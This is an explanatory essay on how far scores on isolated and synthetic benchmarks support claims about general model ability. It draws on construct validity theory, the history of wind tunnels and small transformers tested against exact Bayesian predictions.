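# What Isolated Task Benchmarks Show About General Model Capability

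## What a score on one task is taken to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that machine-learning researchers use to compare models. Many benchmarks consist of an isolated task, which tests one skill apart from the others a system would normally use with it. Examples include adding long numbers and finding a name that appeared earlier in a text. The task is also synthetic if a program generates the questions, so that researchers know the right answers and the difficulty exactly. Such tests are cheap and easy to control. People often draw much broader conclusions from them, for instance that a model can reason, or that one neural network design is better than another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a thesis, starts from the observation that researchers often treat benchmark results and general capabilities as the same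 thing.

GSM8K is a widely used set of grade-school word problems. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) reprints an item in which a boy runs three 60-yard sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out his weekly distance, 540 yards. A program compares the model's final answer with the stored one. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of the items right and its developers announce that it can reason mathematically. They have made two inferences, first from these items to other word problems of the same kind, then from word problems to mathematical reasoning. A school that buys a homework tutor built on the model makes a third, from mathematical reasoning to the performance of a whole system, which includes the software around the model and pupils who phrase their questions badly.

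The inference to other problems of the same kind is ordinary statistics. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the general pattern as M(F) ∧ A → I: measurements M on a set of models F support an inference I only together with assumptions A. Here the measurement is the average error on the n test items,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to question i, yᵢ is the right answer and ℓ is the penalty for a mismatch. The target is the expected error R(f), the average over all the questions that the same source could produce. The measurement estimates the target if the test items are independent of the model (its developers did not train on them), if they are independent draws from one source, and if there are enough of them. With 100 independent questions and a true success rate of 90 per cent, the standard error of the score is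 3 percentage points. With 2,500 questions it is 0.6.

Even this modest inference can fail. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, point out that performance drops significantly on newly written questions similar to GSM8K's, probably because the original questions were in the training data. Adding more questions does not help justify an inference from word problems to mathematical reasoning, because that inference depends on what the problems require of the solver. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, imagine a system that answers 15 of 20 International Mathematical Olympiad questions. They find it fairly reasonable to conclude that the system can also do textbook linear algebra, and far less reasonable to conclude that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. The claim about linear algebra is weaker than they suppose, because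 olympiad setters avoid university mathematics and the two kinds of problem share little content. But they are right that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured.

### Architectures, training and trained models

A score measures a trained model, but many claims in this field are about an architecture. An architecture is the design of a neural network before training, including its layers and the rules for passing numbers between them. Training sets the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, by repeatedly correcting them against examples. The trained model is the architecture together with those weights, so training the same architecture on different data produces a different model, which may get a very different score.

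Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Stoltz and colleagues describe pretraining as training a network on a very large and general body of text, typically to predict the next token. Developers then usually train it further on narrower material, such as answers to questions. Researchers who study isolated tasks often skip pretraining and train a model from random weights on the task alone. Their scores are evidence about what an architecture can learn from that data, not about what a pretrained model can do.

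The usual measure of success at next-token prediction is perplexity, which is lower for a better model. Researchers take the probability that the model gave to each token that in fact came next, and compute

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

over the N tokens of a text. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four equally likely tokens each time. Comparisons hold only between models that cut the same text into tokens in the same way.

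Almost all current large language models use an architecture called the transformer. Its attention mechanism compares the current token with every earlier one, weights each by relevance, and combines their contents in proportion to those weights. Because every earlier token stays individually available, the network can retrieve a name from the first page while processing the last. However, the amount of stored data grows with the length of the text, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of that length.

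A recurrent network, an older design, reads one token at a time and carries forward only a state, a list of numbers of fixed length: new state = g(old state, new token). State-space models work the same way but use a simpler update, linear in the old state, which makes them fast to train on long sequences. Both designs have to compress the past. A state of b bits can take at most 2ᵇ values, so when the possible histories outnumber those values, at least two histories end in the same state and the network cannot tell them apart. Researchers are interested in associative recall, the task of looking up, by its key, a value that appeared earlier in the same input, because it directly tests how well a model retains the past, which is where the designs differ.

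### Four kinds of claim

Suppose researchers train a small transformer and a small recurrent network, both from random weights, on a million sums of two ten-digit numbers. The transformer gets 98 per cent of 1,000 new sums right, and the recurrent network gets 71 per cent. Both score zero on sums of twenty-digit numbers. People might make any of four claims based on this result.

| Claim | What it asserts | Version drawn from the sums | What it still needs |
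|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | A system of this kind can do the thing at all | A transformer can learn ten-digit addition from examples | Almost nothing: a million examples cannot cover the roughly 10²⁰ possible pairs, so memory does not explain the score |
| Ranking | One architecture or model is better than another beyond the test | Transformers are better than recurrent networks at arithmetic | The same order on other tasks, at other sizes, with equal care in tuning |
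| Level | A model has a broad ability to a certain degree | This transformer is very good at arithmetic | Subtraction, division, fractions and word problems, fairly sampled |
| Limit | A kind of system cannot do a thing, now or ever | Transformers cannot add twenty-digit numbers | Proof, or the failure of every plausible change of data, size and number format |

It is easy to be wrong about which method is better even on the test itself, because the researcher who proposes the new method also runs the old one. Stoltz and colleagues cite a re-examination by McGreivy and Hakim of 76 papers that reported machine learning solving a class of equations faster than standard numerical methods. Of these papers, 60 understated the performance of the numerical methods.

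Limit claims are the hardest to support, because a failure has many possible causes. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the Fragile Families Challenge, in which research teams tried to predict how young people's lives would turn out. All the models did poorly, and some researchers wondered whether such outcomes are unpredictable in principle. That conclusion requires ruling out more ordinary explanations, such as a small sample and unrecorded influences. Repeated failures only add support for a limit claim, which a single clean success would refute.

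### Construct validity

Psychologists met the same problem with tests of people. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what a publisher should investigate before releasing a test. Existing ideas of validity suited tests that could be compared with an outside standard, but traits like anxiety had no such standard. The committee's solution was construct validity, and two of its members gave the classic account of it in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). A construct is an attribute or ability that a test is meant to measure but that no one can observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the test score as a measure of the construct.

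Cronbach and Meehl's worked example starts from a test X whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. That coefficient fully describes how well X predicts sweating. The claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, and they support it with a pattern of results. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims, which counts against the rival interpretation that it measures academic aspiration. Cronbach and Meehl call the system of laws that ties a construct to observations and to other constructs a nomological network, and they hold that a construct gets all its meaning from this network.

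Sometimes the pattern of correlations can be used to estimate how much of the variation in scores a trait accounts for. Suppose a supposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and the theory treats creativity as independent of knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16 per cent, of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that does require creativity, that suggests creativity accounts for at least 36 per cent. Reporting the resulting range of 36 to 84 per cent, though it is wide, is more honest than simply calling the test "valid".

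Validity therefore belongs to an interpretation of the score. As Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this into a procedure in which one spells out the chain of inferences and assumptions from responses to conclusion, then judges whether each is plausible. He adds that more ambitious interpretations tend to be more useful but are harder to validate. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, likewise treats validity as a matter of degree. GSM8K scores can therefore be good evidence about school word problems and poor evidence about logical reasoning without any fault in the benchmark.

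Writers on AI evaluation divide the evidence for construct validity into several parts, in slightly different ways. One part is content validity, the extent to which the items cover the construct. GSM8K's problems need only basic arithmetic and no proofs, so they leave out much of mathematical reasoning. Bean and colleagues give a subtler example, a benchmark that reuses questions from a no-calculator exam. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how a model handles larger numbers.

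A test has convergent validity if its scores rise and fall with scores on other tests of the same construct, and discriminant validity if they do not follow scores for things the construct excludes. GSM8K's creators acknowledged that its problems are difficult partly because they require reading comprehension as well as logical reasoning, and the problems also require arithmetic. A model that reasons well but multiplies badly will lose marks, and the total score does not identify the cause. The creators gave their own model a calculator to reduce such arithmetic errors.

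Criterion validity is the correlation of the score with a separate outcome that people already trust or care about. Cronbach and Meehl's employer wants a block test to predict something useful and doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) says that anyone who uses reasoning scores to choose a language model for filling in tax forms should check that those scores correlate with skill at tax forms. Often there is no trustworthy outcome to check against. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of evidence about properties such as situational awareness, omits criterion validity from its scheme because no gold-standard measures of those properties exist.

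What a construct could be in a language model is itself in dispute. The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and causes the differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this asks too much in the case of language models, where researchers have traced internal mechanisms mainly for narrow behaviours such as addition, and he prefers Cronbach and Meehl's networks. For human reasoning psychologists already have one, which places reasoning among related abilities such as working memory and leads them to expect that people strong in one will tend to be strong in the other. Some studies of language models instead report very high reasoning scores beside very low working-memory scores. Either the benchmarks are poor or the human network does not fit the models, and the scores alone cannot settle which. Freiesleben would suspect the benchmarks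 first. Whichever is right, a short reasoning test tells an examiner a lot about a person because decades of research have shown what usually goes with a high score, and an examiner of models cannot simply borrow that research. (Statistical models of many benchmark scores at once are one attempt to supply the equivalent.)

### What benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues examined how much benchmark makers consider any of this. They began with 46,114 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers chose 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The reviewers then answered 21 questions about each one, covering what ability the benchmark was meant to measure, what task and scoring it used, and on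 what grounds.

Reasoning was among the most common targets, at 18.5 per cent. Most papers (78.2 per cent) defined the ability they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8 per cent of those definitions to be contested. In 61.2 per cent of cases, the ability combined several others. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks, while 40.7 per cent made some use of constructed ones, such as invented conversations followed by questions about what each speaker believes. Exact matching with a stored answer was by far the most common scoring method. Only 16.0 per cent of papers gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compared models. Just over half (53.4 per cent) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to; 35.2 per cent compared it with other benchmarks for similar abilities, and 31.2 per cent with a more realistic setting.

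One reviewer coded most of the papers alone. On the 46 that two people coded, agreement was moderate (mean kappa 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so small differences between these percentages mean little. The sample also misses benchmarks that companies release outside conferences. The review counts only what authors wrote down, so a benchmark whose paper offers no argument for its validity may still predict something useful, though readers can't tell from the paper whether it does. The verdict on GSM8K is that it is a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but its validity is less clear when its makers extend their claims from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

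### The sceptics and the practical reply

Some critics go further and doubt that any benchmark could support a claim about general ability. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) named their paper, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, after a children's book in which Grover, the Sesame Street character, visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world. They compared the museum to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, which averages a model's results over nine language tasks. Researchers had treated top scores on both as milestones towards flexible, general systems. Raji, Bender and colleagues argued that any dataset is a finite selection made for some purpose and so cannot stand for ability in general. The paper predates ChatGPT, but its argument concerns datasets and does not depend on the models tested.

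In *Line Goes Up?*, Fodor (2025) argues that developers fit language models to benchmarks by training on the questions or by choosing designs that score well on them. He also argues that few benchmark makers show any link between their tasks and real work, and that models often learn surface regularities instead of the structure of a problem. He cites results from SciEval, a science benchmark, on which GPT-4 scored 65 per cent on public physics questions and 26 per cent on freshly generated ones. In another experiment he cites, BERT, an early transformer, learned a logical deduction task almost perfectly. When the researchers drew test problems from the same space by a slightly different procedure, its accuracy on the harder ones fell close to chance.

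These results seriously weaken level claims about the models in question. They bear less on Fodor's conclusion about language models in general, which is close to a limit claim and rests largely on systems that were already old when he wrote. In February 2025 he suspected that models might answer FrontierMath, a set of unpublished research-level problems with numerical answers, by "complex but superficial heuristics". Benjamin Todd records in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that models had reached 94 per cent on it by September 2026. A heuristic that is right more than nine times in ten on such problems is hard to tell apart from competence at them. Fodor's doubt about how far that competence extends remains, because higher scores on the same benchmark cannot resolve it.

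Cronbach and Meehl describe a check that also applies to the concern about fitting models to benchmarks. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as their test score, the score still measures something worth having, but not if coaching raises the score alone. Models trained on benchmark-like problems should likewise be tested on tasks unlike those in their training.

The practical reply to sceptics of narrow tests is that the alternative has usually been no test at all. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace modern benchmarking to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the American military research funder, which had spent years funding machine vision and translation projects that made grand promises, and could not tell whether anyone was making progress. In the late 1980s it imposed shared tasks, public training data and scoring on data that the competitors had not seen, so anyone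 could rerun the comparison. A trial of a whole system in a hospital or a company is slow and expensive, and the model has often changed by the time it ends. On an isolated task, a researcher can change one part of an architecture, hold everything else fixed and repeat the run in an afternoon. Even Raji and colleagues grant the value of quick, repeatable comparison.

There is some evidence that the comparisons carry over to new tasks. Salaudeen and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of current practice, note that when a new architecture or training procedure improves results on several benchmarks, it tends to improve them on a new, real-world task as well. This supports ranking methods by their results on several benchmarks. There is much less support for ranking them by a single task, and neither kind of result shows how capable a model is in absolute terms.

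## Wind tunnels and why tests on scale models work

Engineers have tested small models of aircraft in artificial winds since the nineteenth century. Some machine-learning researchers defend synthetic tasks by comparing them to this practice, and one group calls its tests of small transformers "Bayesian wind tunnels". A wind tunnel is a duct in which a fan blows air past a stationary model while a balance measures the forces on it. These forces are the same as if the model were moving through still air at the same speed. It is less obvious why a measurement on a model should hold for an aircraft twenty times as large.

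A small model often doesn't behave like a larger version of the same machine. As children, Wilbur and Orville Wright built copies of a toy that lifted itself into the air with a rubber spring. The small copies flew, but a much larger one worked badly, and Orville recalled in testimony reprinted by NASA (2023) that they had not understood why. Part of the reason is that a toy twice as long, wide and high weighs about eight times as much, but its blades have only four times the area. The pattern of the airflow can also change with size, which was the harder problem for people who tested models.

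### Dynamic similarity

At speeds well below that of sound, steady flow around a fixed object obeys the equation

ρ(u·∇)u = −∇p + μ∇²u,

where u is the air's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, ρ is its density and μ is its viscosity, or internal friction. The left side is mass times acceleration for a small parcel of air, and the right side is the force on it from pressure and friction. Now measure every length in units of the wing's length L, every speed in units of the airspeed V, and every pressure in units of ρV². The equation becomes

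(u·∇)u = −∇p + (1/Re)∇²u, where Re = ρVL/μ.

Size, speed, density and viscosity now appear only in Re, the Reynolds number, which has no units. It is the ratio of the air's inertia to its friction. If two wings have the same shape, meet the air at the same angle and have the same Reynolds number, the same equation describes both, so the air flows around them in the same pattern. Engineers call this dynamic similarity. The force on a wing is F = CρV²L², and the coefficient C depends only on the shape, the angle and Re, so an engineer can measure C on a model and use it for the aircraft.

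A wing that is 2 metres from front to back and flies at 40 metres per second in ordinary air (ρ = 1.2 kg/m³, μ = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ kg/m·s) has a Reynolds number of about 5.3 million. A 1/20-scale model at the same speed and pressure has a Reynolds number of about 270,000, which is 20 times too small. Slowing the air to a twentieth of the speed would make it 400 times too small. Raising the speed to 800 metres per second would match the full-size Reynolds number, but that is more than twice the speed of sound, where shock waves change the flow completely.

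The remaining option is to change the air. Munk's *On a new type of wind tunnel* (1921) points out that compressing air increases its density but not its viscosity. At 20 atmospheres the air is 20 times denser, so the model's Reynolds number is again 5.3 million at 40 metres per second. The force on the model is 20 × (1/20)² = 1/20 of the force on the real wing, so the engineer multiplies the reading by 20.

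### The Variable Density Tunnel

Osborne Reynolds published the experiments behind the Reynolds number in 1883, but for almost forty years engineers could not make use of it in wind tunnels. Margoulis (1921) wrote in *A New Method of Testing in Wind Tunnels* that tunnels reached Reynolds numbers 15 to 25 times lower than those of flight.

The Wrights' 1901 tunnel was a trough 16 inches wide with a wind of 27 miles per hour. At that speed, a model wing 5 centimetres from front to back would have had a Reynolds number of about 40,000. *Wind tunnel tests of wings at Reynolds numbers below 70 000* (Laitone, 1997) found that in this range a thin curved plate gives more lift for its drag than a conventional rounded wing section. The early experimenters found the same, and according to Flying magazine, their tests of very small models at very low speeds supported the mistaken belief that thin wings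 were better in general. By 1917 Ludwig Prandtl had a tunnel at Göttingen that was large enough for realistic conditions, and he quickly found that thick sections were superior. Smithsonian Magazine's *What the Red Baron Never Knew* describes much of the tunnel work of the First World War as misdirected, because it went into finding the best curvature for a thin wing when a thick, rounded leading edge mattered more. The measurements on small models may well have been accurate, but the ranking of thin wings above thick ones did not hold at full size.

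These tunnels were still useful, because even an unmatched test can be a big improvement on inaccurate lift tables. After their 1901 gliders produced less lift than the accepted tables predicted, the Wrights tested over 150 wing shapes in two weeks and used the results to design their successful 1902 glider and their 1903 aeroplane.

In the early 1920s, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), NASA's predecessor, began comparing models with a real aircraft, a Curtiss "Jenny" biplane, at its Langley laboratory. *Building a Research Establishment*, a chapter of a NASA history, says the comparison supported tunnel testing in general but showed that the coefficients engineers had used to scale up their results were unreliable. Max Munk, a former student of Prandtl's, had already proposed putting a whole tunnel inside a pressure tank. The NACA hired him and finished the Variable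 Density Tunnel in 1923. Its test section was 5 feet across, and it ran at up to about 20 atmospheres with a wind of 51 miles per hour. At that pressure, a 1/20-scale model had about the same Reynolds number as the full-size aircraft flying at 51 miles per hour, but only about half that of the aircraft at 100 miles per hour.

The same tunnel could also run at ordinary pressure, which allowed a direct test of how much the Reynolds number matters. *Characteristics of Propeller Sections Tested in the Variable Density Wind Tunnel*, by Jacobs, compares six sections of the same basic shape, with thicknesses from 4 to 20 per cent of their front-to-back length. Each was tested at 1 and 20 atmospheres, which gave Reynolds numbers of about 170,000 and 3.5 million. At 1 atmosphere the thickest section reached a maximum lift coefficient of 1.46, against 1.34 for the 12 per cent section. At 20 atmospheres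 the thickest reached only 1.18 and the 12 per cent section reached 1.49, so anyone who had used the low-pressure results to choose between them for maximum lift would have picked the wrong one.

By contrast, the angle at which lift is zero and the rate at which lift grows with angle were nearly the same at both pressures for all but the thickest section. Jacobs could calculate the zero-lift angle quite accurately from the section's outline, using a theory that leaves out viscosity. If such a theory predicts a property well, that property should not depend much on the Reynolds number. So aerodynamicists had some basis for trusting certain low-pressure results, though not those for maximum lift.

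### What a tunnel leaves open

Near the speed of sound, engineers have to match the Mach number, the airspeed divided by the speed of sound, as well as the Reynolds number. When gravity affects the motion, as when a model spins freely through the air, they have to match the Froude number, V/√(gL), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a 1/20-scale model in ordinary air, matching each of the three numbers requires a different speed.

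| Number to match | Formula | Speed needed, relative to the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Reynolds | ρVL/μ | 20 times |
| Mach | V divided by the speed of sound | the same |
| Froude | V/√(gL) | about 0.22 times |

Testing in dense gas at flight speed can satisfy both the Reynolds and Mach conditions. The National Transonic Facility at Langley does this with cold nitrogen under pressure, because cooling a gas makes it denser and less viscous. The Froude condition still requires a lower speed, so engineers usually have to decide which effects matter most for their question and accept errors in the others.

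The air in a tunnel may also differ from the atmosphere. A history from USC notes that researchers struggled to reconcile results from different tunnels between 1909 and 1918. *The Langley Two-Dimensional Low-Turbulence Pressure Tunnel* (von Doenhoff and Abbott, 1947) describes the air in the Variable Density Tunnel as quite turbulent, and the usual correction for this did not work well for drag. In 1938 Langley tested a low-drag wing section in a new tunnel with smoother air and measured about half the drag previously found for sections of similar thickness. Both the shape and the tunnel had changed, so this comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from the air. A later test in the new tunnel gives better evidence. Engineers tested a single section before and after installing seven layers of fine screens, which cut the turbulence to roughly a tenth of its earlier level. With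 the screens in place, the section's drag began to rise only at a markedly higher Reynolds number.

Walls and supports add further errors. In a 5-foot tunnel, a model with a span of more than about 3½ feet is too close to the walls. Jacobs and Abbott gave formulas to correct for the walls in *The N. A. C. A. Variable-Density Wind Tunnel*, but wrote that engineers usually neglected the effect of the supports on the model. Their later *Airfoil Section Data Obtained in the N. A. C. A. Variable-Density Tunnel* presents results corrected for support interference.

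Interference drag is a different kind of problem, because better measurements of the parts do not remove it. It is the drag of a combination minus the drag of its parts measured alone:

D(interference) = D(wing and fuselage together) − D(wing) − D(fuselage).

Suppose a wing alone has a drag of 100 newtons and a fuselage alone has 80, but together they have 200. The extra 20 newtons come from how the two flows meet. Friction slows the air next to each surface, and the two slow layers merge where the surfaces join. The merged air has little momentum, so it can break away from the surface and leave a turbulent wake. Even perfect tests of each part alone would miss this extra drag. Designers often reduce it by changing the join, for instance with a smooth fairing, but they have to test the parts together to find out how well the fairing works.

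Propellers raised a similar difficulty. Small propellers did not bend as full-size ones did, so tests of them were invalid. Engineers also wanted to know how a propeller worked with the body behind it. In 1927 the NACA opened a tunnel 20 feet across that could hold a full-size fuselage with its engine and propeller. In 1931 it added one large enough for whole aircraft with wingspans of up to 45 feet.

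Engineers still fly new aircraft before they trust them, because even a full-scale tunnel holds the aircraft in place in a steady wind, while a flight includes gusts, changes of speed and a pilot who reacts to them. In a 1901 lecture that NASA reprints, Wilbur Wright said that people already knew how to build adequate wings and engines but had not yet solved balance and steering. He recalled an 8,000-pound machine that lifted itself from the ground in 1893 and then crashed because its operators could not balance it, which measurements of lift would not have prevented.

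### Galileo's method and the biologist's mouse

A wind tunnel works by keeping the important influences in the same proportion as in flight. Physicists also learn from artificial conditions that remove influences altogether. Galileo rolled balls down smooth slopes and reasoned about how bodies would fall without air, and Physics of Language Models appeals to his example.

*Galilean Idealization* (McMullin, 1985) distinguishes two ways of simplifying. In construct idealisation, the scientist simplifies the description, for example by treating a surface as frictionless. In causal idealisation, the scientist simplifies the physical situation, for example by pumping the air out of a chamber. On McMullin's account, Galileo realised that one can understand a complicated situation by studying its causes separately and then combining them.

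Bakshi (2022), in *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind*, sets out an example from the philosopher John Norton that shows how the combining works. A body of unit mass falls from rest through air that resists it with a force k times its speed v. Then dv/dt = g − kv, and the solution is

v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + …

In a vacuum, v = gt. In air, this law overstates the speed, and from the next term in the series, the error for short falls is a fraction of about kt/2. If k is 0.01 per second, the error is 1 per cent after 2 seconds and 58 per cent after 100 seconds.

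A vacuum experiment therefore supports a claim about what gravity does by itself. To predict a fall through air, a physicist also needs the law of air resistance and a rule for combining the two forces, which in this case is simple addition. The drag on an aircraft is not simply the sum of the drag measured on its wing and fuselage separately, so those measurements are not enough to predict it. McMullin argues that adding omitted details back improves a model only if the model captured the real structure to begin with, and he treats such improvement as evidence that it did. Bakshi finds this "a cheap way out". McMullin's argument is reasonable once the improved model has made good predictions, but it gives little help in deciding beforehand whether to trust a simplified model.

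Some interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks compute their answers, defend their work on toy networks by comparing it to Gregor Mendel's work on peas. Reviewers often ask for proof that a finding about a small network applies to large language models. The researchers reply that Mendel studied peas because he could separate, cross and count their traits, which let him see a regularity in heredity. Researchers can sometimes trace the entire computation of a small network trained to compute a logical formula, and see whether it uses the formula's structure or a shortcut. They can train the network again to check whether the same mechanism appears, then look for that mechanism in larger models. They accept that some mechanisms in large models may never appear in small ones.

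This is a good argument for studying small networks, and it relies on weaker assumptions than the wind-tunnel comparison does. Peas share mechanisms of inheritance with other organisms because of common descent. Small transformers share an architecture and a training method with large ones, which is a good reason to look for the same mechanisms in both but does not guarantee that they are there. Mendel failed to reproduce his pea ratios in hawkweed, which mostly makes seed without fertilisation.

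The same researchers cite Judah Folkman, who discovered two drugs that cured cancer in mice by stopping tumours from growing blood vessels, and who was careful to claim only that they worked in mice. Doctors now treat many patients with drugs that act on blood-vessel growth. However, Folkman's two drugs did poorly in American trials, and the drugs that succeeded usually slow a cancer without curing it. The mouse experiments identified a mechanism that also matters in people, but they were a poor guide to the size of the effect. In the terms used for benchmarks above, a model organism can support a possibility claim and suggest where to look next, but a level claim needs evidence from the larger system.

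### How far the analogy reaches

A researcher building a 1/1,000-scale version of a language model could reduce the number of weights, the number of layers, the width of each layer, the amount of training text, the length of the inputs or the size of the vocabulary. Aerodynamicists know which ratios to preserve because they have an equation for the flow. Machine learning researchers have no comparable equation for what a network will learn and no agreed list of quantities to match.

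Scaling laws fill part of the gap. These are curves that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. A common form is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss (the logarithm of perplexity), N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that come from the fit. If α is about 1/3, which is close to some published values, a model with eight times as many weights has half the second term. Such curves can extrapolate a long way. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

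That is an impressive result, but a scaling law is more like the coefficients that the NACA found unreliable than like the Reynolds number. Nobody derived it from the mechanics of learning, and its constants can change with the architecture and the data. Suppose that, with ample data and the same E, the second term is 10/N^0.3 for one architecture and 20/N^0.35 for another. The first has the lower loss up to about a million weights, and the second does at every larger size. A comparison at one small size would give the wrong order for large models, much as Jacobs's low-pressure tests did for thick wings. Researchers who train each architecture at several sizes may be able to predict the crossing. Even then, the curve predicts average loss on a kind of text, and two models with the same loss can differ in how well they recall a name or add numbers.

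Scale-aware parameterisations come closer to dynamic similarity. These are rules for changing a network's starting weights and learning rate (the size of its training steps) as the network gets wider. Each unit adds up signals from n units in the previous layer. The starting weights are random, so their contributions partly cancel, and the sum grows like √n. Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the effects of those changes add up and grow like n. To keep the sums at a steady size, the starting weights have to shrink like 1/√n and each training change like 1/n. With a common training method, a learning rate of 0.01 at width 256 becomes 0.000625 at width 4,096.

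Researchers can then tune a small network and use the converted settings on a large one. This makes comparisons between architectures fairer, because poor tuning at one size is less likely to decide the result. But the rules mainly concern width and training stability, so they do not imply that a large network will have the same abilities as a small one or learn them in the same order.

Synthetic tasks also differ from wind-tunnel tests in a way that better scaling rules would not fix. A wind-tunnel model has the same shape as the aircraft, but a synthetic task usually has a different structure from ordinary language. It contains one kind of problem, with most of the ambiguity and competing demands removed. In this respect it resembles the vacuum chamber more than the wind tunnel, and a researcher who wants to use it to draw conclusions about language models needs some account of how the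 isolated skill combines with everything else. The success of wind tunnels is therefore weak evidence for the value of any particular synthetic task.

Langley's engineers had theory to rely on, but they also measured models of the Jenny, flew the real aircraft and compared the results. Machine-learning researchers can do something similar by ranking several architectures on a small task, training each at a larger size on ordinary text, and checking whether the order holds. If it does, they have a reason to use the small task for similar architectures at similar sizes, even without a theory of why it works. For a very different architecture, or a model a thousand times larger, they would need to check again.

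## Small transformers tested against exact Bayesian answers

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Aggarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) examines whether transformers carry out Bayesian inference or only produce similar answers by matching patterns. Ordinary text cannot settle this, because nobody knows the correct probability that "however" comes next in a newspaper article. The researchers therefore trained small networks on problems where a short program can compute the correct probability of every possible answer. They call these tests "Bayesian wind tunnels", but the tasks have no counterpart to the Reynolds number, which engineers match to apply wind-tunnel results from a scale model to a full-size aircraft.

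Bayesian inference updates probabilities when new evidence arrives. It starts with a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability. It multiplies each of these by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior. The prediction for the next observation is the average of all the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by the posterior. The entropy of a prediction, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures its uncertainty in bits. It is zero when one outcome is certain and log₂ n when n outcomes are equally likely.

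Training usually minimises the loss, the logarithm of perplexity. If a program picks a hidden rule at random and then generates examples from it, the predictions with the lowest expected loss are the Bayesian ones, whatever the architecture, so a trained network can be expected to come close to them. Wei (2025), in *Bayes-filtered transformers*, therefore calls a transformer trained on such data "Bayesian by construction" in the idealised limit, and asks what prior a real one ends up with. A good score in these experiments means that a small network, after a limited amount of ordinary training, came close to the predictions that minimise expected loss, not that it has a natural leaning towards Bayesian reasoning.

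### The bijection task

A bijection is a one-to-one matching between two sets. In this task, a program matches 20 inputs with 20 outputs at random and reveals the pairs one at a time, and the network has to predict each output before it appears. Suppose it has seen that input 7 goes with output 3 and input 12 with output 19. The next output cannot be 3 or 19, and each of the other 18 has a probability of 1/18. With V outputs in total, the correct entropy after k − 1 pairs is

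H(k) = log₂(V − k + 1).

| Pairs already seen | Outputs still possible | Correct entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4.32 |
| 1 | 19 | 4.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.32 |
| 18 | 2 | 1.00 |

The first pair lowers the entropy by only 0.07 bits, and only the step from two possible outputs to one lowers it by a full bit. Aggarwal and colleagues incorrectly write that every pair lowers it by one bit.

There are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, possible bijections. Training for 150,000 steps with 64 sequences per step uses fewer than ten million of them, so the network cannot do well on new bijections by memorizing old ones. It has to learn the simple rule of spreading probability evenly over the outputs that have not yet appeared.

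A transformer with six layers and 2.67 million weights learned to do this. On 2,000 new bijections, its entropy differed from the correct value by an average of 0.003 bits. A match in entropy does not prove correct inference, although Aggarwal and colleagues treat it as proof. After one pair, for example, a network could get the entropy right by spreading its probability evenly over 19 outputs, but still predict wrongly because it included the output already used and omitted one that is still possible. However, they also compared the full sets of probabilities and found that the model's probability for any event was off by less than 3 percentage points. The network's answers are therefore close to the Bayesian ones, although the paper's frequent use of "exact" is too strong.

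### Hidden states, regression and recall

A hidden Markov model is a system that moves at random between states that no one can see and gives off a visible signal at each step. Suppose someone in a windowless office judges the weather by whether a colleague arrives with an umbrella, and is 80 per cent sure that yesterday was wet. If 70 per cent of wet days and 20 per cent of dry days are followed by a wet one, the chance of rain today is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 60 per cent. The colleague carries an umbrella on 90 per cent of wet days and 30 per cent of dry ones. When the umbrella appears, the chance of rain rises to 0.54/(0.54 + 0.12), or 82 per cent. In general, the probability αₜ(s) of state s at step t is

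αₜ(s) ∝ E(oₜ | s) Σ T(s | s′) αₜ₋₁(s′),

where T gives the probabilities of moving between states, E gives the probability of the observed signal oₜ in each state, and the sum runs over the previous states s′.

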